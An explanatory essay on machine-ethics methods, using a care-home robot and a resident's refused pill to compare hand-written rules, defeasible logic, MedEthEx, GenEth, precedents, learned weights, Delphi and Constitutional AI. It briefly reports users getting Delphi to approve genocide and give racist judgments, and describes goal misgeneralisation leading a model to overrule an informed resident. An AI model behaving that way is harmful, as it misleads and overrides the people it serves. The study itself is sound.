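Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers first agree on relevant principles, such as autonomy and privacy. They choose a practical proxy for each principle, such as consent for autonomy, and match it to what the robot can do to produce simple rules. They then look for ways each rule could threaten another principle, try to resolve any conflicts by adding exceptions, and check the revised rule for new problems.

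One of their rules first requires the robot to open the curtains whenever the user asks. This respects the user's autonomy, but someone outside might see her undressed. The group therefore adds an exception. If she is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. But a refusal might upset her badly, so they add that the robot should open the curtains after all if she is highly distressed.

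The order of the exceptions encodes a moral judgment that privacy outweighs an ordinary request and serious distress outweighs privacy. Writing this judgment down lets a carer dispute it, for example by pointing out that a user with dementia might be distressed for reasons unrelated to the curtains and be mortified later to learn that the neighbours had seen her. "Highly distressed" is also open-textured, and the robot has to judge from the user's voice and face whether it applies.

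People can miss conflicts between rules even when they check each one carefully. Another rule in the same set requires the robot to close the curtains when dressing the user, unless they are on the third floor or above. If a user on the ground floor is undressed and highly distressed, and asks the robot to open the curtains while it is dressing her, one rule requires the robot to open them and the other to close them. On the fourth floor, the robot may leave the curtains open while it dresses her, but if they are closed and she calmly asks it to open them, it must refuse to protect her privacy.

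A program could find both problems. The two rules depend on five yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is dressing her, whether she has asked for the curtains to be opened, whether she is undressed, whether she is highly distressed, and whether they are on a high floor. That makes 32 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. Townsend and colleagues describe their process as a proof of concept and leave a formal rule language and verification methods to separate work. Their discussions with stakeholders would still be necessary, because a program can detect that two rules conflict but can't determine which should take priority.

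### When exceptions multiply

The curtain rule already has two exceptions. Townsend and colleagues suggest a third, for when it is night and the lights are off, and there could be many more. The philosopher John Horty, whom they quote, doubts that anyone could write a rule that included all its exceptions, and says that "no satisfactory rule of this form has ever been displayed". Even if someone did, the rule would be too long for anyone to learn or check.

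Defeasible logic partly solves this problem. The designer writes a default, adds each exception as a separate rule, and gives it priority over the rules it defeats.

```
r1: asks_open                              => open
r2: asks_open, undressed                   => keep_closed
r3: asks_open, undressed, highly_distressed => open
r4: asks_open, undressed, lights_off        => open

r2 beats r1;  r3 beats r2;  r4 beats r2
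```

Adding the exception for darkness took one new rule and one priority, and the designer didn't have to rewrite the other rules. A designer can use the list before it is complete. But exceptions can also conflict with one another. Ten exceptions make 45 pairs, and someone has to decide which rule takes priority in every pair that can apply at once and lead to opposite conclusions. The default also applies when a fact is missing, as it did with Ben's unrecorded rumour, so the curtains will open if the camera fails to detect that the user is undressed.

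### The cost of working out the answer

Even a perfect set of rules might take too long to apply. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) studies how the number of steps needed to solve a moral problem grows with the problem's size, usually in the worst case. A problem is tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as its square. If the number grows exponentially, even a moderately large problem can take too long for any computer to solve.

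Suppose the robot has to choose which of several optional tasks to do this evening. If each task's value is independent of the others, the robot can consider them one at a time. But vacuuming might be harmless on its own and cruel just after Ben has finally fallen asleep. If any combination can have its own value, the robot may have to compare them all to be sure of finding the best. At a billion combinations a second, this comparison takes about one second for 30 tasks, 13 days for 50 and more than 36 years for 60.

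Stenseke finds similar difficulties in predicting consequences, reasoning with logic and learning from examples, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Model checking also gets harder as the system grows, because each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations. A checker that easily handles the obstacle robot's two beliefs may struggle with forty.

This is a strong argument against a machine that always finds the best action in any situation, but few designers need such a machine. Stenseke mostly analyses exact solutions and points out that good approximations sometimes take much less computation. The amount of computation also depends on the principle. A program can check a plan against a ban on lying by looking at each action once, whereas a program that maximises total benefit has to compare the plan with the alternatives. In *Moral Permissibility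 of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) extend several principles from single actions to whole plans and study how hard each is to apply.

In small cases, moral reasoning may take up little of the running time. The program by Berreby and colleagues took 1.8 seconds on the medical example, with 1.6 seconds spent simulating events and 0.16 seconds reaching verdicts under all the principles. Running everything as a single program instead of in stages took 14 seconds. That would be fast enough for a committee advising on treatments, but too slow for a robot trying to stop someone from falling.

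A narrow domain helps with both exceptions and computing time, because fewer facts can vary. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) recommends designing moral machines around the particular human practice they will work in. A robot that helps people dress meets the same few situations every morning, so its designer can check most of them exhaustively. That advantage shrinks if the care home later has the robot hand out medicines too, because someone then has to check the new rules against the old ones and allow for new exceptions, such as a resident who refuses a pill because she is upset about something unrelated.

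## Learning principles and weights from encoded cases

The people who wrote rules for the dressing robot had to decide that privacy outweighs an ordinary request. A program can learn some of these priorities from example cases instead. People still choose the morally relevant features and score some cases on them, and experts give a verdict on each case. The program then works out how the features could combine to produce those verdicts.

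The robot's response to Ben's refusal depends on how the duties are combined. Accepting the refusal scored (2, -1, -1) for autonomy, harm and benefit, and notifying Dana scored (-1, 1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, -2, -2), where positive numbers favour accepting and negative ones favour notifying. If the three duties have equal weight, the total is 3 - 2 - 2 = -1, so the robot should notify Dana. If autonomy counts double, the total is 6 - 2 - 2 = 2, so it should accept the refusal.

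The answer changes when the weight on autonomy passes 4/3. If Dana says that the robot should accept, the designer learns that autonomy weighs more than 4/3, but not whether it weighs 1.5 or 5. Verdicts on other cases can narrow the range or show that no weights fit.

### MedEthEx: a principle from four verdicts

MedEthEx learned its principle from four cases in which a patient rejects a treatment. The health worker can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and colleagues took the verdicts from their project's ethicist and from the published judgments of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Here are the differences between the options, as accepting minus trying again:

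| What the patient refuses, and why | Autonomy | Harm | Benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | 3 | -4 | -4 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of untrue rumours | 2 | 0 | -2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he wrongly believes he is free of cancer | 2 | -2 | -2 | Try again |
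| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, probably because of depression | 2 | 0 | -4 | Try again |

No positive weights fit both the first case and the third. In the antibiotic case, three times the weight on autonomy must exceed four times the combined weight on harm and benefit, so autonomy must weigh over a third more than the other two duties together. But the chemotherapy case requires it to weigh less than their combined weight. Doubling the weight on autonomy, which made the robot accept Ben's refusal, would make the doctor press the religious patient to take his antibiotic.

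Anderson and colleagues used inductive logic programming partly because weights are too limited. The technique searches for a rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In MedEthEx, a positive example is the better option's scores minus the worse option's scores. Swapping the options produces a negative example, so four verdicts yield eight examples.

The rule consists of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for every difference. One option is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The program starts with every minimum at -4, the lowest possible value, so that every option counts as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimums until the clause no longer covers any negative example. If the clause also stops covering some positive examples, the program adds another clause for them. MedEthEx ended with four:

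```
Option A is preferable to option B if, for A minus B:

   autonomy >= 3
or autonomy >= -1  and  harm >= -1  and  benefit >= -3
or autonomy >= -2  and  harm >= 1
or autonomy >= -2  and  benefit >= 3
```

Ben's fully autonomous refusal meets the first clause, so the robot accepts it. If he is refusing because of the rumour about his memory, the values for notifying minus those for accepting are (-2, 2, 2), as in the chemotherapy case. This meets the third clause, so the robot notifies Dana.

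Together, the clauses express the principle the robot followed earlier, which covers all 18 possible cases. It calls for accepting the nine fully autonomous refusals and two of the others, and for challenging the remaining seven. Some of its clauses apply well beyond the cases they were learned from. Anderson and colleagues call part of this generalization "somewhat speculative" and rely on later cases to correct it.

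Simple weights fail partly because of the scoring scale. A fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than a partly autonomous one, although the ethicists treated full autonomy as decisive. Simple addition reproduces all 18 verdicts if a partly autonomous refusal counts 3 towards accepting and a fully autonomous one counts 13, with each point of difference in harm counting 2 and each point in benefit counting 1. But to choose these numbers, someone has to notice that full autonomy needs its own value.

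The Andersons later built the learned principle into EthEl, a reminder system that does a similar job to Ben's robot. An overseer, probably a doctor, enters the greatest harm that missing a drug could cause and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The case for notifying the overseer grows stronger as the hours pass. If Ben believes the rumour, a robot like this could leave him alone at first and notify Dana later in the evening.

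### GenEth: adding features as cases arrive

MedEthEx started with three duties and a fixed scale. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a successor that starts with neither and builds both in a dialogue with an ethicist. One of the paper's examples is a car that can take control from its driver.

In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist decides that the car should not take over. The options differ only in how much they respect the driver's autonomy, so the first principle has one clause, about autonomy. In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. GenEth adds a clause that favours staying in the lane. In the third case, the driver is speeding to a hospital. This introduces two features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people, but the existing principle gives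 the right verdict. The fourth case involves a bale of hay in the road and a vehicle close behind, and requires a wider scale for harm and collisions. After six cases, the principle has five clauses.

GenEth also checks for pairs of cases with identical scores but opposite verdicts. When it finds one, the ethicist must correct a verdict, add a feature or use finer degrees. This automates part of the search for missing distinctions, but it misses those that don't change the verdict, such as whether a refusal was caused by a rumour or by depression.

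The driving principle can contradict itself. Under one clause, an option is preferable if it is better at keeping the car in its lane, and under another, if it is better at preventing imminent harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and taking control would steer the car back. Taking control meets the first clause and leaving the driver in charge meets the second, so each option counts as preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson accept that six cases can't cover everything a driving system might do, and expect further cases to refine the principle. The five features allow only about 18,000 combinations of differences on the scales used, so a designer could check them all for such conflicts without waiting for an accident or consulting another ethicist.

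Inductive logic programming can also learn the intermediate rules needed to apply a professional code. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) combines it with hand-written rules for a chatbot. The paper argues that ethical codes are too abstract to apply directly, and that experts can't write intermediate rules for every situation.

### GenEth's test against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatments, search and rescue, and driving. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched. The other four gave the same answer as the program 95 times out of 112 (85%). On every question, most of the ethicists chose the program's answer.

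About 60% of the test questions came from the training cases, for which the program had already received the verdicts. On those questions, the test mainly measures whether other ethicists share the project's judgments, so the overall figure is weaker evidence of how well the principles handle new cases.

The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about refused treatments, the dilemma for which MedEthEx had learned its principle. Anderson and Anderson think agreement would rise if the questions pointed more clearly to the ethical features. It probably would, but the test would also become easier. Ethicists who read a less explicit description might notice a consideration that the features leave out, and their disagreement would then be useful to the designer.

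### Relying on experts' intuitions

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to using ethicists' intuitions as training data at all. They argue that moral intuitions respond to irrelevant details and that ethicists' intuitions are not significantly better than other people's. They acknowledge that their evidence for the second claim is indirect, because it concerns how well ethicists' behaviour matches their beliefs.

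They also point out that the method gives no guidance where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson answer that machines shouldn't decide in those areas, and that GenEth can at least show whether the disagreement is about features, degrees or weights. This is a reasonable limit on what to build, but it helps less with a robot already in use because, as Hooker and Kim reply, not choosing is also a choice. For example, if the robot does nothing about Ben's pill, Dana won't hear about it.

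They also raise an objection about autonomy, imagining a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which pleases the media and raises the share price for ten thousand shareholders. They argue that the violation of her autonomy would have to score -10,001 to rule this out, whereas -2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This is a good objection to adding up benefits across people, but MedEthEx doesn't do that. Its maximum score is 2, and under its first clause an action with a large enough advantage in autonomy is preferred whatever the benefits. A drawback of the cap is that a large benefit to one resident and a large benefit to everyone in the home can both score 2.

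Hooker and Kim propose deriving rules from the consistency of an agent's reasons instead. For example, someone who lies whenever it is convenient relies on others not doing the same, since nobody would believe the lies if everyone told them. This approach needs no expert verdicts, but a person still has to describe the reasons for each action, and the description can determine whether the action passes the consistency test.

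### Priorities set by precedents

The philosopher John Horty doubts that anyone could write a rule with all its exceptions, and he has developed an account of precedent that doesn't require one. In his account, a past decision includes the reasons on each side, the outcome and the reason for that outcome. That last reason takes priority over the opposing reasons in the case, and later decisions must not reverse the priorities set by earlier ones.

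Suppose the care home has two refusals on file. Missing her pill posed a health risk to Edith, but the nurse accepted her refusal because Edith understood what the pill was for. Frank also understood what his pill was for and faced the same risk, but he had already missed two doses, so the nurse decided that the robot should notify her.

```
Edith:  understands       beats  health_risk
Frank:  two_missed_doses  beats  understands
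```

On Monday, Ben refuses his pill because it makes him dizzy. He understands what it is for, but missing it poses a health risk. The robot has to accept his refusal. Notifying Dana because of the risk would reverse the priority from Edith's case, and Ben's dizziness is another reason to accept.

By Thursday, Ben has missed two doses. In Frank's case, missed doses outweighed understanding, but Frank wasn't dizzy, so the precedents allow Dana to decide either way. If she accepts the refusal, she has to rely at least partly on the dizziness, because relying on Ben's understanding alone would reverse the priority from Frank's case. Her decision then becomes a third precedent.

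In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), Ilaria Canavotto and Horty propose acquiring a machine's moral knowledge in this way, following the practice of common-law courts. Nobody has to foresee every conflict or write the complete principle. Different nurses can settle the conflicts they meet, as long as they respect earlier decisions. However, a poor early decision also binds later ones until someone overrules it.

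MedEthEx's clauses extend beyond the cases the ethicists judged, so it may give an answer that nobody has endorsed. A program based on precedents can instead detect when the file doesn't settle a case and ask Dana. This is safer when someone is available to answer, but the program may have to ask often early on.

Horty is also involved in a project with the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis. According to its Viennese funder, WWTF, the project aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use and explain. It also aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions, much as lawyers reason from cases.

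### Estimating the weights of reasons

The precedents couldn't settle whether Ben's understanding and dizziness together outweigh two missed doses. With numerical weights, a program could add the two reasons and compare. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) make the related criticism that Horty's earlier theory of reasons has no natural way to combine the strength of reasons, because it ranks them without numbers.

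In their own model, each reason has a direction and a weight, and other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel the reason. In their example, you have promised your mother that you will eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece is sitting beside you. Your mother sees her and releases you from the promise. Your niece stole a toy earlier and regrets it.

| Reason | Original weight | Weight after other facts |
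|---|---|---|
| Eat it: you promised | 2 | 0, because your mother released you |
| Eat it: you would enjoy it | 2 | 2 |
| Give it: your niece is hungry | 3 | 3 |
| Give it: she would enjoy it | 2 | 2 |
| Don't give it: she stole a toy | 3 | 1, because she regrets it |

Eating the cake scores 2 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 - 1 = 4, so you should give it to your niece. If she had no regrets, both options would score 2 and either would be permissible.

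The links between facts let the model by Alcaraz and colleagues express combinations that weights alone cannot. Suppose two of Ben's drugs balance each other's side effects, so that missing one is dangerous but missing both is harmless. The robot should notify Dana only if he misses exactly one. With simple weights, if missing either drug is enough to justify notifying her, missing both must be an even stronger reason. With the links, missing each drug can cancel the reason that comes from missing the other. But a person has to add the links, because the program learns only the weights.

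They use a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection, to find the weights. It starts with ten sets of weights and scores each by how many training verdicts it reproduces. The better sets tend to survive, some sets exchange parts with others, and random changes introduce new values. After 100 rounds, or sooner if a set reproduces every training verdict, the program returns the best set found.

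The training cases were artificial. A program generated a large random network of reasons and modifying facts, gave them weights, and used the network to produce 500 cases with verdicts. The algorithm trained on 200 of these cases without access to the weights, and then had to predict the permissible options in the other 300.

| Test | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|
| Network of 50 considerations | 90% to 95%, depending on the formula for combining weights |
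| Network of 100 considerations | Well above 80% |
| 50 considerations, with a 40% chance of replacing each training verdict at random | 91% to 95% |
| No training, all weights equal | 62% to 73% |

The last row shows that the hand-written structure is enough to get most verdicts right before the program learns anything. That structure specifies which facts count for or against each option and which facts modify others. Alcaraz and colleagues attribute 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy to good weights, but that appears to be the gap between equal weights and a perfect score. On networks of 50 considerations, the trained program's gain over equal weights was about 22 to 28 points.

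The results show that the search can recover enough about the weights to predict verdicts when a model of weighted reasons is correct and someone has supplied its structure. They aren't evidence that weighted reasons match human moral judgment, because a model of that kind produced the verdicts. Alcaraz and colleagues say they haven't tested the framework on real-world data and that it isn't ready for use.

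The program's tolerance of bad training data is impressive, but the errors were random, so they didn't consistently favour any other set of weights. People's errors may follow a pattern. If nurses on a busy ward routinely accept refusals because they have no time to discuss them, the program will learn too high a weight for autonomy.

The learned weights are easy to read, but they may look more precise than the verdicts justify. Dana's verdict on Ben fitted any weight on autonomy above 4/3. Even with 200 cases, quite different sets of weights might give the same answers. The experiments measured how accurate the answers were, not how close the estimated weights came to the hidden ones. A designer could run the search several times and see which weights stay similar before telling a nurse that the robot gives autonomy twice the weight of avoiding harm.

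MedEthEx and GenEth need far fewer examples, partly because they use only a few features. Their clauses are also easier to trace, since the program can cite the training case behind each one. If Dana asks why the robot notified her about the rumour, it can cite the case of the chemotherapy patient.

### Features nobody encoded

Suppose two residents refuse the same pill and have identical scores on all three duties. One told his doctor last month, after a long discussion, that he would stop taking it if it made him dizzy. Dana wants the robot to accept his refusal but notify her of the other man's. No feature records earlier wishes, so no program can learn from these encodings why she treats the two men differently.

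The methods differ in whether they alert the designer. GenEth would report a contradiction and prompt the designer for another feature or a finer score. A program based on precedents could also detect a problem, because Dana's second decision would reverse the priority set by her first. The genetic algorithm would fit one verdict, count the other as an error and continue. Ignoring a verdict is useful when a nurse has pressed the wrong button, but in this case it hides the only evidence that a feature is missing. A designer who estimates weights should therefore list the training cases that the best weights get wrong, and ask the nurses about them before treating them as noise.

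Even this check fails if the missing feature never varies in the training cases. If every resident in those cases can speak, there will be no conflicting verdicts to show that the encoding omits how a resident refuses. The robot may then have no suitable features to represent a resident who can only refuse by pushing the pill away.

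## Judging with little explicit representation

A designer who can't foresee every way a resident might refuse a pill may prefer to write down very little. One low-reliance approach is a program that calculates its answer from a few quantities, such as how much pleasure or danger each choice would bring. Another is a model that learns from examples which actions people approve of. The calculation leaves out anything that has no number. The learned model's answer can depend on almost any detail of a situation, and it may be hard to find out which detail the answer depended on.

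### Jeremy's sum

Jeremy, the utilitarian adviser, follows Bentham's idea that ethics is a kind of arithmetic. In its full form, the calculation for each option is

total net pleasure = sum over everyone affected of (intensity × duration × probability),

where displeasure counts as negative. The option with the highest total is right, and options that tie for the highest total are equally right.

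Jeremy, the program that Anderson and colleagues built, needs less information. For each person and each option, the user chooses one of five levels, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (-2), and one of three likelihoods, which count as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The user doesn't enter a duration. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results.

That omission could change the answer in Ben's case. Suppose accepting his refusal carries a small chance of a stroke, and if Dana is notified, Ben will probably take the pill and feel dizzy for a day. The stroke would affect him for 1,000 days.

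| Calculation | Accept | Notify | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy's inputs | -2 × 0.2 = -0.4 | -1 × 0.8 = -0.8 | Accept |
| With duration in days | -2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = -400 | -1 × 0.8 × 1 = -0.8 | Notify |
| With duration and a stroke risk of 1 in 100,000 | -2 × 0.00001 × 1,000 = -0.02 | -1 × 0.8 × 1 = -0.8 | Accept |

Jeremy gives the same answer as the last row, but only because two errors cancel out. It leaves out how long a stroke's effects last, and its lowest likelihood, one in five, is far too high for a single missed pill. A user who saw only the verdict would have no reason to suspect either error.

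Anderson and colleagues think that an ideal version of Jeremy could apply its theory better than people do, because a program does the arithmetic strictly, favours nobody and can consider every option. They judge an ethical theory by whether it is consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. In their view, Jeremy's theory can pass the first three tests but fails the last, which is why they moved on to the separate duties of MedEthEx. The score someone gives a duty in MedEthEx is still meant to reflect the quantities used in Jeremy, including intensity, duration and the number of people affected.

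### A robot that simulates its next moves

Jeremy relies on a user for its estimates, but a robot can sometimes make its own. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, equipped a small wheeled robot with a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts how each possible move would affect the robot and anyone nearby. Every half second, it can test about 30 moves by simulating the next ten seconds.

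They explain the idea with a robot and a human both heading towards a hole. Each outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a low-speed collision scores 4.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
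| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the move least dangerous for the human. Here it moves right and blocks her path.

The hand-written moral content consists of this rule, the danger scores and a decision about which moving objects count as people. With so little content, each number matters a great deal. Suppose the person is very frail and the designer scores a collision as 10. All four moves are then equally dangerous for her, so the robot chooses the move safest for itself and lets her fall. Reversing the preference in the rule would make the robot steer people towards the hole.

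In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the human and the hole was a virtual square on the floor. When the first robot was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When the stand-in headed for the hole, the robot intercepted it every time. The team then added a second stand-in at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in a blog post with the same title as the paper:

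| Stand-ins saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

The robot had time to save at least one of them. When it saved neither, it had often started towards one stand-in, detected the danger to the other, changed direction and lost too much time. Its successes depended on small accidental differences in position and timing, which led the simulator to detect one danger before the other.

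The robot chooses again whenever new predictions arrive, and nothing commits it to a rescue it has begun. A rule to finish the first rescue before starting another would probably have prevented much of this dithering. Winfield says the team considered such a rule but left it out, partly because ethicists, not engineers, should make that decision, and partly to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a product, leaving the rule out would also be a moral decision, and a poor one if the robot often saved nobody as a result.

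The team had also done most of the input encoding. They gave the robot the hole's location, and an external tracking system supplied everyone's position. The simulator ran on a laptop with a pre-programmed model of the arena, so the robot couldn't respond if the arena changed.

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, a later post about the same work, argues that consequences are a practical starting point because a simulator can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. This is convincing when physics determines the outcome. A simulator could predict that Ben is about to trip over a rug. But ten seconds after he refuses a pill, nothing has happened to him, so the simulator would rate accepting his refusal and notifying someone as equally safe.

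### From calculating to learning

In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik suggest that learned systems are arguably also utilitarian by design, because training maximises or minimises a score. But a model trained on moral verdicts is scored on how well it agrees with the people who gave them. If those people condemn every lie, the model scores best by condemning every lie, however much happiness a particular lie would bring. The training method therefore doesn't determine which moral view the model learns. Vishwanath and Slavkovik are more convincing when they say that designers have no control over what such a system learns.

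### Guarini's network

The particularist Jonathan Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini took up the suggestion and trained a small network on cases of killing and letting die.

*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a version that reads a case one phrase at a time. The phrases specify who acts, whether that person kills or lets someone die, who the victim is, and any motives and consequences. A layer of 24 hidden units, which are numbers inside the network, builds a summary of the case. A single output unit then gives 1 for permissible or -1 for impermissible. For example, the output should be -1 for "Jill kills Jack to make money", but 1 if Jill kills Jack to defend herself and the innocent, and saves many innocent lives.

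Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. Nobody gave it a rule about killing, but people had chosen the two actions, six motives and eight consequences it could take as input, and phrases such as "in self-defence" and "out of revenge" already pick out what matters morally. The network therefore needed no written principles, but it did depend on a hand-made list of features. Like MedEthEx, it could not represent Ben's complaint about Dana.

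Guarini then examined what the network had learned. When he gave it a killing with no motive or consequence, it classified the killing as impermissible. When he replaced the action with an input it had never seen and kept the consequence "freedom from an imposed burden", it classified the case as permissible. This suggests that killing counted against an action and that escaping a burden counted in its favour.

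Guarini was particularly interested in an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argues that if you may disconnect yourself, then a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Some people accept the first claim but reject the second because they see disconnecting as letting die and abortion as killing. Guarini trained the network to give the same verdicts as these people. It learned to classify letting someone die to escape a burden as permissible, and killing for the same reason as impermissible.

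The network judged one of the killings impermissible, but by a statistical measure of distance, its hidden units represented the case as closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini's explanation is that escaping the burden outweighs killing in the hidden units, but the connections from those units to the output reverse this, so the network still classifies the killing as impermissible. He thinks something similar may happen in people who judge abortion after rape impermissible and are then surprised by how persuasive they find Thomson's comparison.

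Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, gives Dancy only limited support. He found that a network might classify non-trivial cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was "more problematic". Someone persuaded by Thomson notices that two similar cases have received different verdicts, then either finds a relevant difference or changes one verdict. The network can't do this. It contains information about the similarity but can't express a reason, for its own use or anyone else's, so another process would have to extract that information and reason with it.

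In another paper on the later network, Guarini argues that it behaves as if it had contributory standards, under which a feature always counts in the same direction, though its weight may vary. Killing consistently moved cases towards "impermissible", which would be hard to explain if the network treated each combination of features as an indivisible whole. A system without written principles may therefore still behave as if it had some. This is better evidence about the network than about morality, because a network trained on verdicts in which killing always counts against an action will tend to learn that pattern. Verdicts chosen to illustrate Dancy's holism might have produced a different one.

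### Delphi

Delphi works without the fixed list of phrases. A user types any statement or question, and the model returns a category and a short written judgment. Its builders began with T5-11B, a general language model with 11 billion parameters. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), they trained it first on common-sense questions and then on the Commonsense Norm Bank. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the builders' own preprint, describes this bank as 1.7 million judgments on everyday situations, taken from existing datasets. Crowd workers made the judgments, which covered social norms, short stories and prejudiced remarks, among other things, and the builders kept them unchanged.

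The result was impressive for its time. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports on the 2021 version of Delphi and gives an example of how it responded to context. Delphi called ignoring a phone call from one's boss bad, including during workdays, but justifiable for someone in a meeting. Nobody had written a rule about meetings, whereas in a rule-based system someone would have had to think of that exception first.

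Ninety per cent agreement still means disagreement in one case in ten, and the average doesn't show which cases those are. Delphi's builders reported that it had difficulty with illegal acts. For example, being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, whereas an emergency might. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* tested Delphi on different amounts for Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi approved of $15, $15,000 and $15 million, and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors to the public website also got it to produce racist and sexist judgments and to approve of genocide. Within days, the site added a disclaimer, and it later required users to accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

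The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. It presents Delphi as a model that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States. It reports that Delphi handles new situations better than language models without this training, but has limited cultural awareness and is prone to pervasive biases.

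Soon after the project's release, Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised it in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). The original preprint had said that the data represented diverse judgments, regardless of the workers' age, gender or background. Talat and colleagues objected that it gave no evidence that the workers differed in these ways. They added that even good demographic records wouldn't show how diverse the workers' moral views were, and that all the source datasets relied to some degree on Reddit. The examples might come from a narrow range of people even if they covered many topics.

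Describing Delphi as a predictor of American judgments answers part of this criticism, because it no longer implies that the model's outputs represent people in general. The preprint also calls the judgments "descriptive", meaning that they record what people think and don't establish what is right. But this makes Delphi less useful as a moral adviser, since a prediction that most American crowd workers would notify Dana doesn't establish that Ben's robot should. Jiang and colleagues draw on the political philosopher John Rawls to support their approach, but Lamberti and colleagues, cited by Vishwanath and Slavkovik, object that the project leaves out his account of justice.

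The lack of written principles also makes it hard to say which moral theory Delphi follows. Jeremy's theory can be read from its formula, but *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* had to investigate Delphi's by putting questions to the website. Such questions need careful design. For example, Delphi's builders had found that it rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian would agree, but so would many people who think both are wrong. To separate the two views, one would have to ask whether running over one person is better than doing nothing.

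### Principles written in prose

Current language models can discuss Ben's refusal at length without having been trained on a set of moral verdicts. Their developers do write moral principles for them, but in ordinary prose rather than as formal rules.

```
Formal:  SoundRefusal(x) => accept(x)

Prose:   Respect a resident's informed choices, even unwise ones,
         but make sure somebody who can help knows of a serious risk.
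```

If a reasoner has the formal rule and the fact that Tuesday's refusal was sound, it must conclude that the robot should accept the refusal. If the principle is written in prose instead, developers can include the text in a model's training data, have the model write answers guided by it, or use it to grade answers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that similar answers become more likely. Developers can also include the text in the model's prompt each time it answers. In either case, people can read the principle and argue about it, but nothing in the program guarantees that the model applies it.

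The advantages of prose partly make up for this. The sentence above covers Ben's dizziness, the rumour and the drug that nobody can safely stop overnight, without mentioning any of them. A nurse can understand it and propose a change. It is also open-textured throughout, so the model has to decide what counts as "informed" and "serious".

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained an assistant with a short list of written principles. The model first answered prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, criticised its answers against a principle, and rewrote them. Anthropic then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better, and further training rewarded the kind of answer it chose. People wrote the principles but didn't have to label answers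 as harmful or harmless. The assistant tended to explain its objections to a harmful request instead of evading it.

Written principles can therefore be useful even when no program reasons with them formally. But the model interprets the principle each time it criticises or compares an answer, so if it misinterprets "informed", the training will reinforce the mistake. Good answers in training also don't ensure good conduct elsewhere. Vishwanath and Slavkovik mention goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a stand-in for its intended goal and then performs poorly when tested. Suppose the residents in the training examples who understood their pills also happened to refuse politely. The model might learn to respect polite refusals instead of informed ones, and then overrule a well-informed resident who swears at it. A model that respects refusals in a chat window therefore needs separate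 testing when it controls a robot that delivers pills.

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a set of prose principles for how its models should behave. The February 2025 version ranked the company's firm rules first, then instructions from a product's developer, then instructions from the product's user.

A ranking like this settles only some conflicts. In the care home, Ben's instruction is to leave him alone, Dana's may be to report every missed dose, and both may count as users. Principles in prose can also conflict, as Ross's duties do. Respect for Ben's choices favours accepting his refusal, while concern about harm may favour telling Dana. The prose lists what to consider, but the model still has to decide which consideration counts for more. MedEthEx's clauses settle that question only for the 18 cases they cover.

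### Missing representations or unreadable ones

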